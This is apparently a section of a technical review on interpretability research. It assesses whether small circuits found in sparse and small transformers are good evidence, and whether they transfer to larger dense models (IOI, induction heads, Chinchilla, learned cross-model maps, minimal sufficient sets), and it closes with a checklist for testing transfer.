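Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a single MLP weight to zero in an otherwise intact model, without optimising a mask, and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes up to 100 short Python rules that might describe those places, such as "the current word is import or from".

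Scoring a rule involves removing the weight everywhere, then restoring it only where the rule applies. A rule is good if this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight only at the other positions recovers at most 25%. The rule may apply to no more than half of all positions, which excludes rules that are nearly always true. The strictest measure requires the average score over ten new samples of text to be reliably high.

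| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed the strictest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights. The sparse models do better, and the comparison between Drori's two models is especially useful because both were trained on the same stories. Since the rest of the model stays in place, the result can't come from a mask that creates a new computation. Sparse training therefore seems to make some individual weights easier to understand, though most still fail the test.

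The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and they cover only nearby tokens, so the method may miss weights with more complex roles. One weight in the string-closing circuit lowers the probability of a closing mark while the string is open. The best rule for it based only on the current token scored −0.98, because the same mark can open or close a string. A rule that looked back up to eight tokens scored 0.83.

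Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also found that one of the circuit's two neurons responds to double quotation marks and the other to single ones. The inputs to the double-quote neuron matter in several settings, including strings after an equals sign and quotation marks after a colon. The string-closing circuit describes these neurons' role in only one task.

Sheng and Fu found that the circuits in their sparse proof-writing transformer and in a dense version of it shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. A small circuit in a sparse model is therefore not evidence that a dense model uses the same connections.

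### When a small circuit is good evidence

A small circuit that performs a task shows that a few of the model's parts can be enough when the others are held at fixed values. This reveals less about the model if the same search could easily have found a circuit for something the model doesn't do. Drori's nonsense task provides a useful baseline. It needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. If a claimed circuit is no smaller than circuits for several nonsense tasks of similar complexity, its size is no evidence that the model uses it.

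The evidence for the string-closing circuit includes more than its size. Each connection has an understandable role, the query check used ordinary text, and tests of single weights found related functions in the full model. The nested-list circuit also has support from outside its own task, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict errors that the unpruned model then made on long lists. This evidence would be hard to explain if the circuits were only artifacts of the search.

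The sixteenfold difference is less reliable as a measure of how much simpler the sparse models are. It is an average over 20 tasks, and nobody explained most of those tasks' circuits by hand. It also counts edges, which sparse models have few of to begin with. A stronger comparison would count nodes, require the circuits to match the full models' outputs on new kinds of prompt, and prevent normalisation from amplifying what remains after pruning.

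Even then, showing necessity requires separate evidence. The full-model knockouts support the claim that these circuits matter as a group, but they don't show that any single node is indispensable. Removing a node and repeating the search would test that, but only if the search can't easily produce a spurious circuit.

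## Carrying a circuit from a small model to a larger one

Researchers study circuits in small models partly because they hope the results will hold in larger ones, where full searches are infeasible. Some kinds of component recur at many sizes, and larger models can solve a task in broadly the same steps. Even then, a circuit may not stay minimal, because a larger model may have several components for a step that a small model does with one.

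### What could carry over

The claim that a circuit transfers can mean four things. The table uses the IOI task as an example.

| What carries over | Example claim about the larger model | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | It finds the repeated name, then copies the other one | Take the internal value that marks the repeated name from one prompt, insert it into a run on another, and check that the answer changes to match |
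| Kinds of component | It has heads that detect repetition and heads that copy names | Score every head for that behaviour on new text, then ablate the high scorers and a matched control |
| Wiring | The first group of heads controls where the second group looks | Patch only the connections between the groups, and measure the change in attention and output |
| Behaviour | It makes the same unusual mistakes | Predict errors from the small circuit before running the larger model |

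Two models can follow the same steps with different components, or make the same mistakes for different reasons. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two code models on two languages and found circuits for the same concepts in both, but at different depths and built up differently over the layers. With only two models, the comparison can't show whether the training data, the architecture or the starting weights caused the difference.

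None of the four claims implies that minimality carries over. A small model might have one name-mover head whose removal breaks the behaviour, but in GPT-2 small, removing all three name movers did little because backups took over. The copying step may still be necessary in the larger model even if a particular head is not. To test this, a researcher has to remove every component that can perform the step, including the backups.

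### Two heads and twenty-six heads

Adhikari's one-layer model solves symbolic IOI with two heads, while GPT-2 small uses 26 heads that work in several steps. Adhikari suggests that circuits in broadly trained models may be overly complex because the same weights serve many tasks, and that training on one task reveals simpler mechanisms.

This is plausible because heads that detect repetition or copy words are useful for much ordinary text. But Adhikari didn't vary the number of tasks, and the two models differ in at least three other ways.

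First, Adhikari's sequences follow a fixed template in which the names always occupy the same three positions, so a head can learn to attend to those positions. When he trained the same design without position information, accuracy fell from 100% to about 70%. Choosing at random between the two names would give 50%. GPT-2 small has to find names wherever they occur in a sentence.

The small model also has only eight tokens in its vocabulary and eight dimensions, so it could give each token its own direction. GPT-2 small has to fit about 50,000 tokens into 768 dimensions.

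Finally, the larger circuit contains redundancy. Wang and colleagues' reduced version performed almost as well with 13 heads, so redundancy could explain about half of the head count, but it could not explain why the circuit needs several steps.

Two experiments would help separate these explanations. One would train the two-head design on many templates and hundreds of names, adding heads or layers until it succeeded. The other would train a model the size of GPT-2 small on IOI alone. If that model still developed backups and a long chain of steps, having to learn other tasks couldn't be the cause. Adhikari doesn't establish how complex the sentences must be before a model needs the multi-step mechanism. For now, the two-head circuit is weak evidence about which heads GPT-2 small could do without, because GPT-2 small solves a harder version of the task.

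### Early evidence from induction heads

The first broad case for transfer concerned induction heads. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers during training and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. They defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises the attended token's logit.

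In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement came at that time too. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced this ability.

Olsson and colleagues described their evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mostly correlational for large ones. They identified induction heads by their behaviour because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLP blocks. Their results therefore support the claim that the same kind of component recurs in larger models, but they don't show that the same wiring produces it in each model or that any particular induction head is necessary.

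### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium and Pythia

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium. They used path patching, which changes a component's output only along chosen routes to later components. Every class of head that Wang and colleagues had described was also active in the larger model.

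One class of attention heads had a different role in the larger model. In GPT-2 medium, the one active negative name mover attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and makes that name less likely, instead of lowering the likelihood of the right answer. This head was the most important one for the logit difference, and a researcher who carried over its harmful role along with the label "negative name mover" would have been wrong about its effect.

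*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar helpful role for such heads in Pythia. These heads are the closest counterpart to the second head in Adhikari's model, which lowers the repeated name's score relative to the other name's. The tiny model may therefore have learned a step that some larger models use, but without most of the surrounding steps.

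Tigges and colleagues identified the IOI algorithm in Pythia-160M and measured how well the same three steps accounted for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating everything that could influence the same point. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, where heads copy the right name or suppress the wrong one. The scores stayed fairly stable as training continued, even though individual heads changed function. One head in Pythia-160M became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, while performance on the task stayed steady.

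This is good evidence for a shared algorithm, with two reservations. With a score of 50%, there may be much that the expected heads don't explain, and a test built around the steps in one model can miss a different mechanism in another. The larger models' circuits also included duplicate-token heads, which Pythia-160M's circuit lacked.

Circuits tended to be larger in larger models. For each of four tasks, Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG scores and a binary search to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The number of nodes correlated with model size at 0.72 for IOI and subject–verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for choosing a pronoun. The search can't guarantee the smallest circuit, so part of this growth may come from the method. Bayat Makou and colleagues' later result also suggests that circuits grow, since the edges that all their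 Pythia circuits shared accounted for less of the performance in larger models.

All of these tasks are easy enough for small models to do, and the Pythia models share an architecture and a training dataset. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, may behave differently.

### Reuse on another task

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the IOI heads in GPT-2 medium perform a second task, Colored Objects, in which the prompt lists three objects with their colours and the model must give the colour of one of them. The two circuits, each made up of the most important 2% of heads for its task, shared 25 heads. Four heads appeared only in the IOI circuit and three only in the Colored Objects circuit, for an overlap of 78%. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to direct the attention of the heads that copy the answer, away from certain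 positions in IOI and towards certain positions in Colored Objects.

GPT-2 medium gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that an inactive part of the circuit behaved as it does in IOI, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later copying heads also changed as expected from the IOI circuit. This is stronger evidence than the overlap in components, because Li and Subramani's later work on larger models found that even unrelated tasks share many components.

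Evidence since then has been mixed. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Nainani and colleagues found in 2024 that the model reused the IOI circuit on changed prompts, but with extra input edges. In the 2026 paper's own tests, heads chosen on symbolic prompts still had some of the expected effect on versions in ordinary language. But both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads may only handle the answer format.

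### Partial explanations in a 70-billion-parameter model

In an early attempt to scale circuit analysis, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They had no smaller circuit to start from, because the Chinchilla models with 1 and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter about 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, compared with 68% for the largest model.

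The usual methods could still be run on a model this size. Of the model's 5,120 heads and 80 MLP blocks, 32 heads and 13 blocks accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. Patching in all 45 recovered most of the model's performance. But this was a denoising experiment, which finds only a cross-section of the circuit, here mainly its last nodes, so 45 is not the size of the whole circuit.

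Lieberum and colleagues then tried to explain the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the right letter and copy it. They proposed that these heads find the Nth item in a list, where earlier heads supply N. Keeping only three dimensions of the queries and keys was enough for ordinary questions labelled A to D. With random capital letters as labels, this simplified version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the model did poorly and these heads seemed not to contribute. The study identified real components, but its description of what they compute was only partly right.

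Merullo and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 medium that play a similar role to the "content gatherer" heads in Chinchilla's circuit, which bring information about the right answer to the end of the prompt. When they blocked three of these heads from reading the question, accuracy on Colored Objects fell to 35%, close to a random choice among the three colours. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

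### Newer failures

Circuits can fail to transfer even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task. The average overlap between their highest-scoring 5% of edges ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what varied. An unstable search could produce low overlap, but some circuits also failed when tested on another version. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for one version of an entity-binding task had a faithfulness of only 39% on a second version, compared with 93% for the second version's own circuit. The second version's circuit transferred better, with a faithfulness of 96% on the first version, compared with 108% for the first version's own circuit. A researcher who changes both the model and the prompts therefore can't tell which change caused a failure.

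*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that circuits for tasks made up of simpler steps differed between architectures with about a billion parameters. If the same holds for much larger models, each will need its own circuit search. The paper also suggests that classes of models may share a general feature, such as building these circuits on previous-token heads, even when the specific heads and connections differ.

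### Learning a map from one model to another

Instead of matching components by hand, researchers can train a map between models. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, begin with a list of importance scores, one for each head and MLP block in the smaller model. A matrix W converts it into scores for the larger model:

predicted scores = (small model's scores) × W.

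A sigmoid function turns each predicted score into a mask between 0 and 1, which is applied to a component just as Edge Pruning applies masks to edges. Training adjusts W so that the masked model's output stays close to the full model's while the average mask stays small. To test transfer to a new task, Shao and colleagues train W on five of the six tasks and apply it to the remaining one.

Circuits predicted for new tasks by mapping from Llama 3 1B to 3B had an average CPR of 0.44, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for a random map. The table shows CPR for multiple-choice questions, using the best result from several ways of training W. The last column shows how much of the gap between the random map and direct search the learned map closed.

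| Models | Random map | Learned map | Direct search | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

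Shao and colleagues report that the map recovered 28% to 33% of the direct score in Qwen2.5, but a random map recovers about a quarter of it. In Llama, the learned map scored about the same in the 3B and 8B models. The apparent decline comes from the direct search, which did badly in the 3B model and well in the 8B one. The map's success in the 3B model may therefore reflect a weak reference as much as a shared mechanism.

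As a control, shuffling the small model's scores usually lowered the result, so the map does use information about which components mattered in that model. On easy science questions, however, shuffled scores still reached 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the unshuffled scores. Most of the benefit there came from learning which components of the larger model matter for many tasks. The method ranks whole heads and MLP blocks, so it doesn't transfer the connections between them, and any claim that the small model's circuit is minimal doesn't carry over to the larger model.

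### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

Weight-sparse transformers take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best models. The circuits found in sparse models will therefore be most useful if they also explain dense models.

Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. There is a bridge before every attention and MLP block, with an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back. Training penalises inaccurate conversion. It also penalises hybrids, which switch from one model to the other partway through, when their output differs from the dense model's.

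The researchers then chose a channel from a sparse circuit, changed its value, and used the bridge to make the matching change in the dense model. They tried this on two tasks, with two sparse models joined to the same four-layer dense model.

In the first task, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. Gao and colleagues set the channel for the type of quotation mark to the value it has for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

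In the second task, the model predicts whether a line of Python should end in a colon, as after "while True", or a new line, as after "return True". The chosen channel is strongly negative on lines that begin with words such as "if" or "while". Moving it towards that value on a "return True" line made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the increase was less steep. Gao and colleagues say this is consistent with a partial edit of the dense model's representation.

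Both results suggest that the dense model uses information similar to that in the sparse channel. The evidence is weaker for the circuit as a whole, because training had pushed the sparse model to match this dense model, and the experiment changed one channel rather than a chain of steps. Both models had four layers, so the experiment did not test transfer to a deeper model. A test of necessity would remove the corresponding direction from the dense model and compare the damage with that from removing other directions of the same size. Even if this removal made the dense model fail, the sparse circuit's node count would not apply to the dense model.

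### An error predicted from a sparse circuit

The circuit for nested lists led to a prediction that needed no bridge. The model must close a list with one bracket or, if the list is inside another, with two. A head in the sparse model estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. If the signal is 1 at each of b open brackets and 0 elsewhere, the estimate after n tokens is

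b / n.

Averaged over the context, one open bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1, the same as two in 20, so a long nested list can look like a short flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would leave out the second closing bracket on long nested lists, and the unpruned sparse model did. Dense models of similar ability made the same error.

This success in predicting behaviour is surprising, because nobody designed the sparse circuit to describe dense models. It is weaker evidence that the models share an algorithm, since a model could lose track of long lists for many reasons. The averaging account also predicts that an unmatched open bracket in a comment before a flat list should raise the average and make the model write one bracket too many. This attack worked on the sparse model. If it also worked on dense models, a general weakness with long text couldn't explain both errors.

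### The smallest sets that produce one token

Direct measurements in larger models show that surprisingly few components are sometimes enough to produce a prediction. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, searched twelve models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters for the smallest set of components that can produce a single prediction. A component here is one MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head. The test keeps a small set of components at the position that predicts the next token and zeroes all the others there. The kept components then recompute their values from what remains, and the set is sufficient if the model still gives its original top token.

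The search starts with the components that contribute most to the predicted token's logit. If the kept components don't predict that token, the search finds one whose inputs are missing and adds the components that supply them. Once the set predicts the token, the search removes components until removing any other single component would change the prediction. The final set is therefore locally minimal for this one prediction.

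The table gives medians for eight of the models and shows how much the component count depends on the criterion used. The second column gives the number of components that make up 90% of the net contribution to the logit. The third gives the number of top contributors Oskin had to remove from the full model to change its answer.

| Model | Carry 90% of the logit | Removal changes the answer | Sufficient set | Searches that succeeded |
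|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 81 | 12 | 6 | 131 of 150 |
| OPT, 125M | 31 | 6 | 16 | 141 of 150 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 71 | 8 | 4 | 71 of 150 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 132 | 12 | 3 | 65 of 150 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 191 | 9 | 2 | 32 of 60 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 101 | 7 | 6 | 60 of 150 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 162 | 14 | 4 | 102 of 150 |
| Mistral, 7B | 330 | 34 | 2 | 47 of 60 |

The median sufficient set ranged from 2 to 16 components across the twelve models. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models had smaller median sufficient sets but more components that carry the logit, and the number of components whose removal changes the answer showed no clear trend. Random sets of the same size never reproduced a prediction, and sets of the same number of top contributors did so in at most 22% of cases.

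The smallest figures may be too low. In Qwen2.5 7B the search succeeded on only about half of the predictions. If the search fails more often on predictions that need many components, the median leaves those out. Oskin also chose predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3, and confident predictions tend to need fewer components.

### Why two components are not a circuit for a task

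Two components in Mistral 7B can be enough to produce a token because the test removes components at only one position. The whole model still runs at every earlier position, and the kept attention channels can read the results. In an IOI sentence, a sufficient set could simply retrieve information about the right name that intact components had computed at earlier positions. When Oskin instead traced each prediction's dependencies back through Mistral 7B, the median prediction depended on about 11,000 components, or 1.9% of the model.

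A circuit for a task also has to work on many prompts. In Oskin's models, 79% to 100% of the distinct components in the sufficient sets appeared in the set for only one prediction. Combining the sets for 100 prompts could therefore give a circuit of hundreds of components, and that circuit might not work on every prompt.

The sets are not unique either. Oskin repeated the search on his own GPT-2-sized model from a random starting point. The two sets found for each prediction had an average Jaccard index of 0.31, and a fifth of the pairs had no components in common. The components in those pairs can't be necessary even for the single prediction. The test is also lenient, since the top token may stay the same while its probability changes a great deal.

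*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tests small groups of neurons more thoroughly, using questions that require an intermediate answer. In one, the model must identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before it can reach the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question that asks only for the intermediate answer. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models with one to two billion parameters, while replacing the values of 12 random neurons never did.

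Testing all 4,096 subsets showed that the full group was rarely needed to change the answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. The groups kept their effect when the question was reworded, but had much weaker effects on other questions of the same form. Each group is therefore evidence about one question, and the model may not need that group to produce its answer, even though the group can change it.

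Yavuz also found a group of neurons that looks necessary for a task without carrying information specific to the question. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting these 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, but replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model relied on for every question. A researcher who found such neurons in both a small and a large model could easily mistake them for a shared mechanism for recalling capitals.

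### Checking transfer in a new model

1. Test whether the new model can do the task, using the same prompts as before. If it can't, a missing circuit says nothing about transfer. Then vary the wording, the length and the position of key words.

2. State which of the four claims is at issue and what result would count against it. For the algorithm, for example, specify which internal value should change the answer, and to what.

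3. Score components for the behaviour that defines each kind, on text unrelated to the task. Ablate the high scorers together and compare the damage with that from matched components. Don't assume that a component has the same role as its namesake in the smaller model.

4. Patch the connections between groups and report how much of the total effect they explain. If the expected route explains only half, look for another one.

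5. Run a new search that doesn't use the small circuit, repeat it on several sets of prompts, and test each circuit on the others' prompts. This gives a rival mechanism a chance to appear. When using a learned map between models, also run it with shuffled scores from the small model.

6. Use the small circuit to predict at least two different errors, preferably in opposite directions, and record the predictions before running the larger model.

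7. Start again on minimality, and repeat every removal test that the small circuit had to pass. Report the new model's own count, along with the unit it counts (heads, neurons or edges) and whether it covers one prediction or the whole task.
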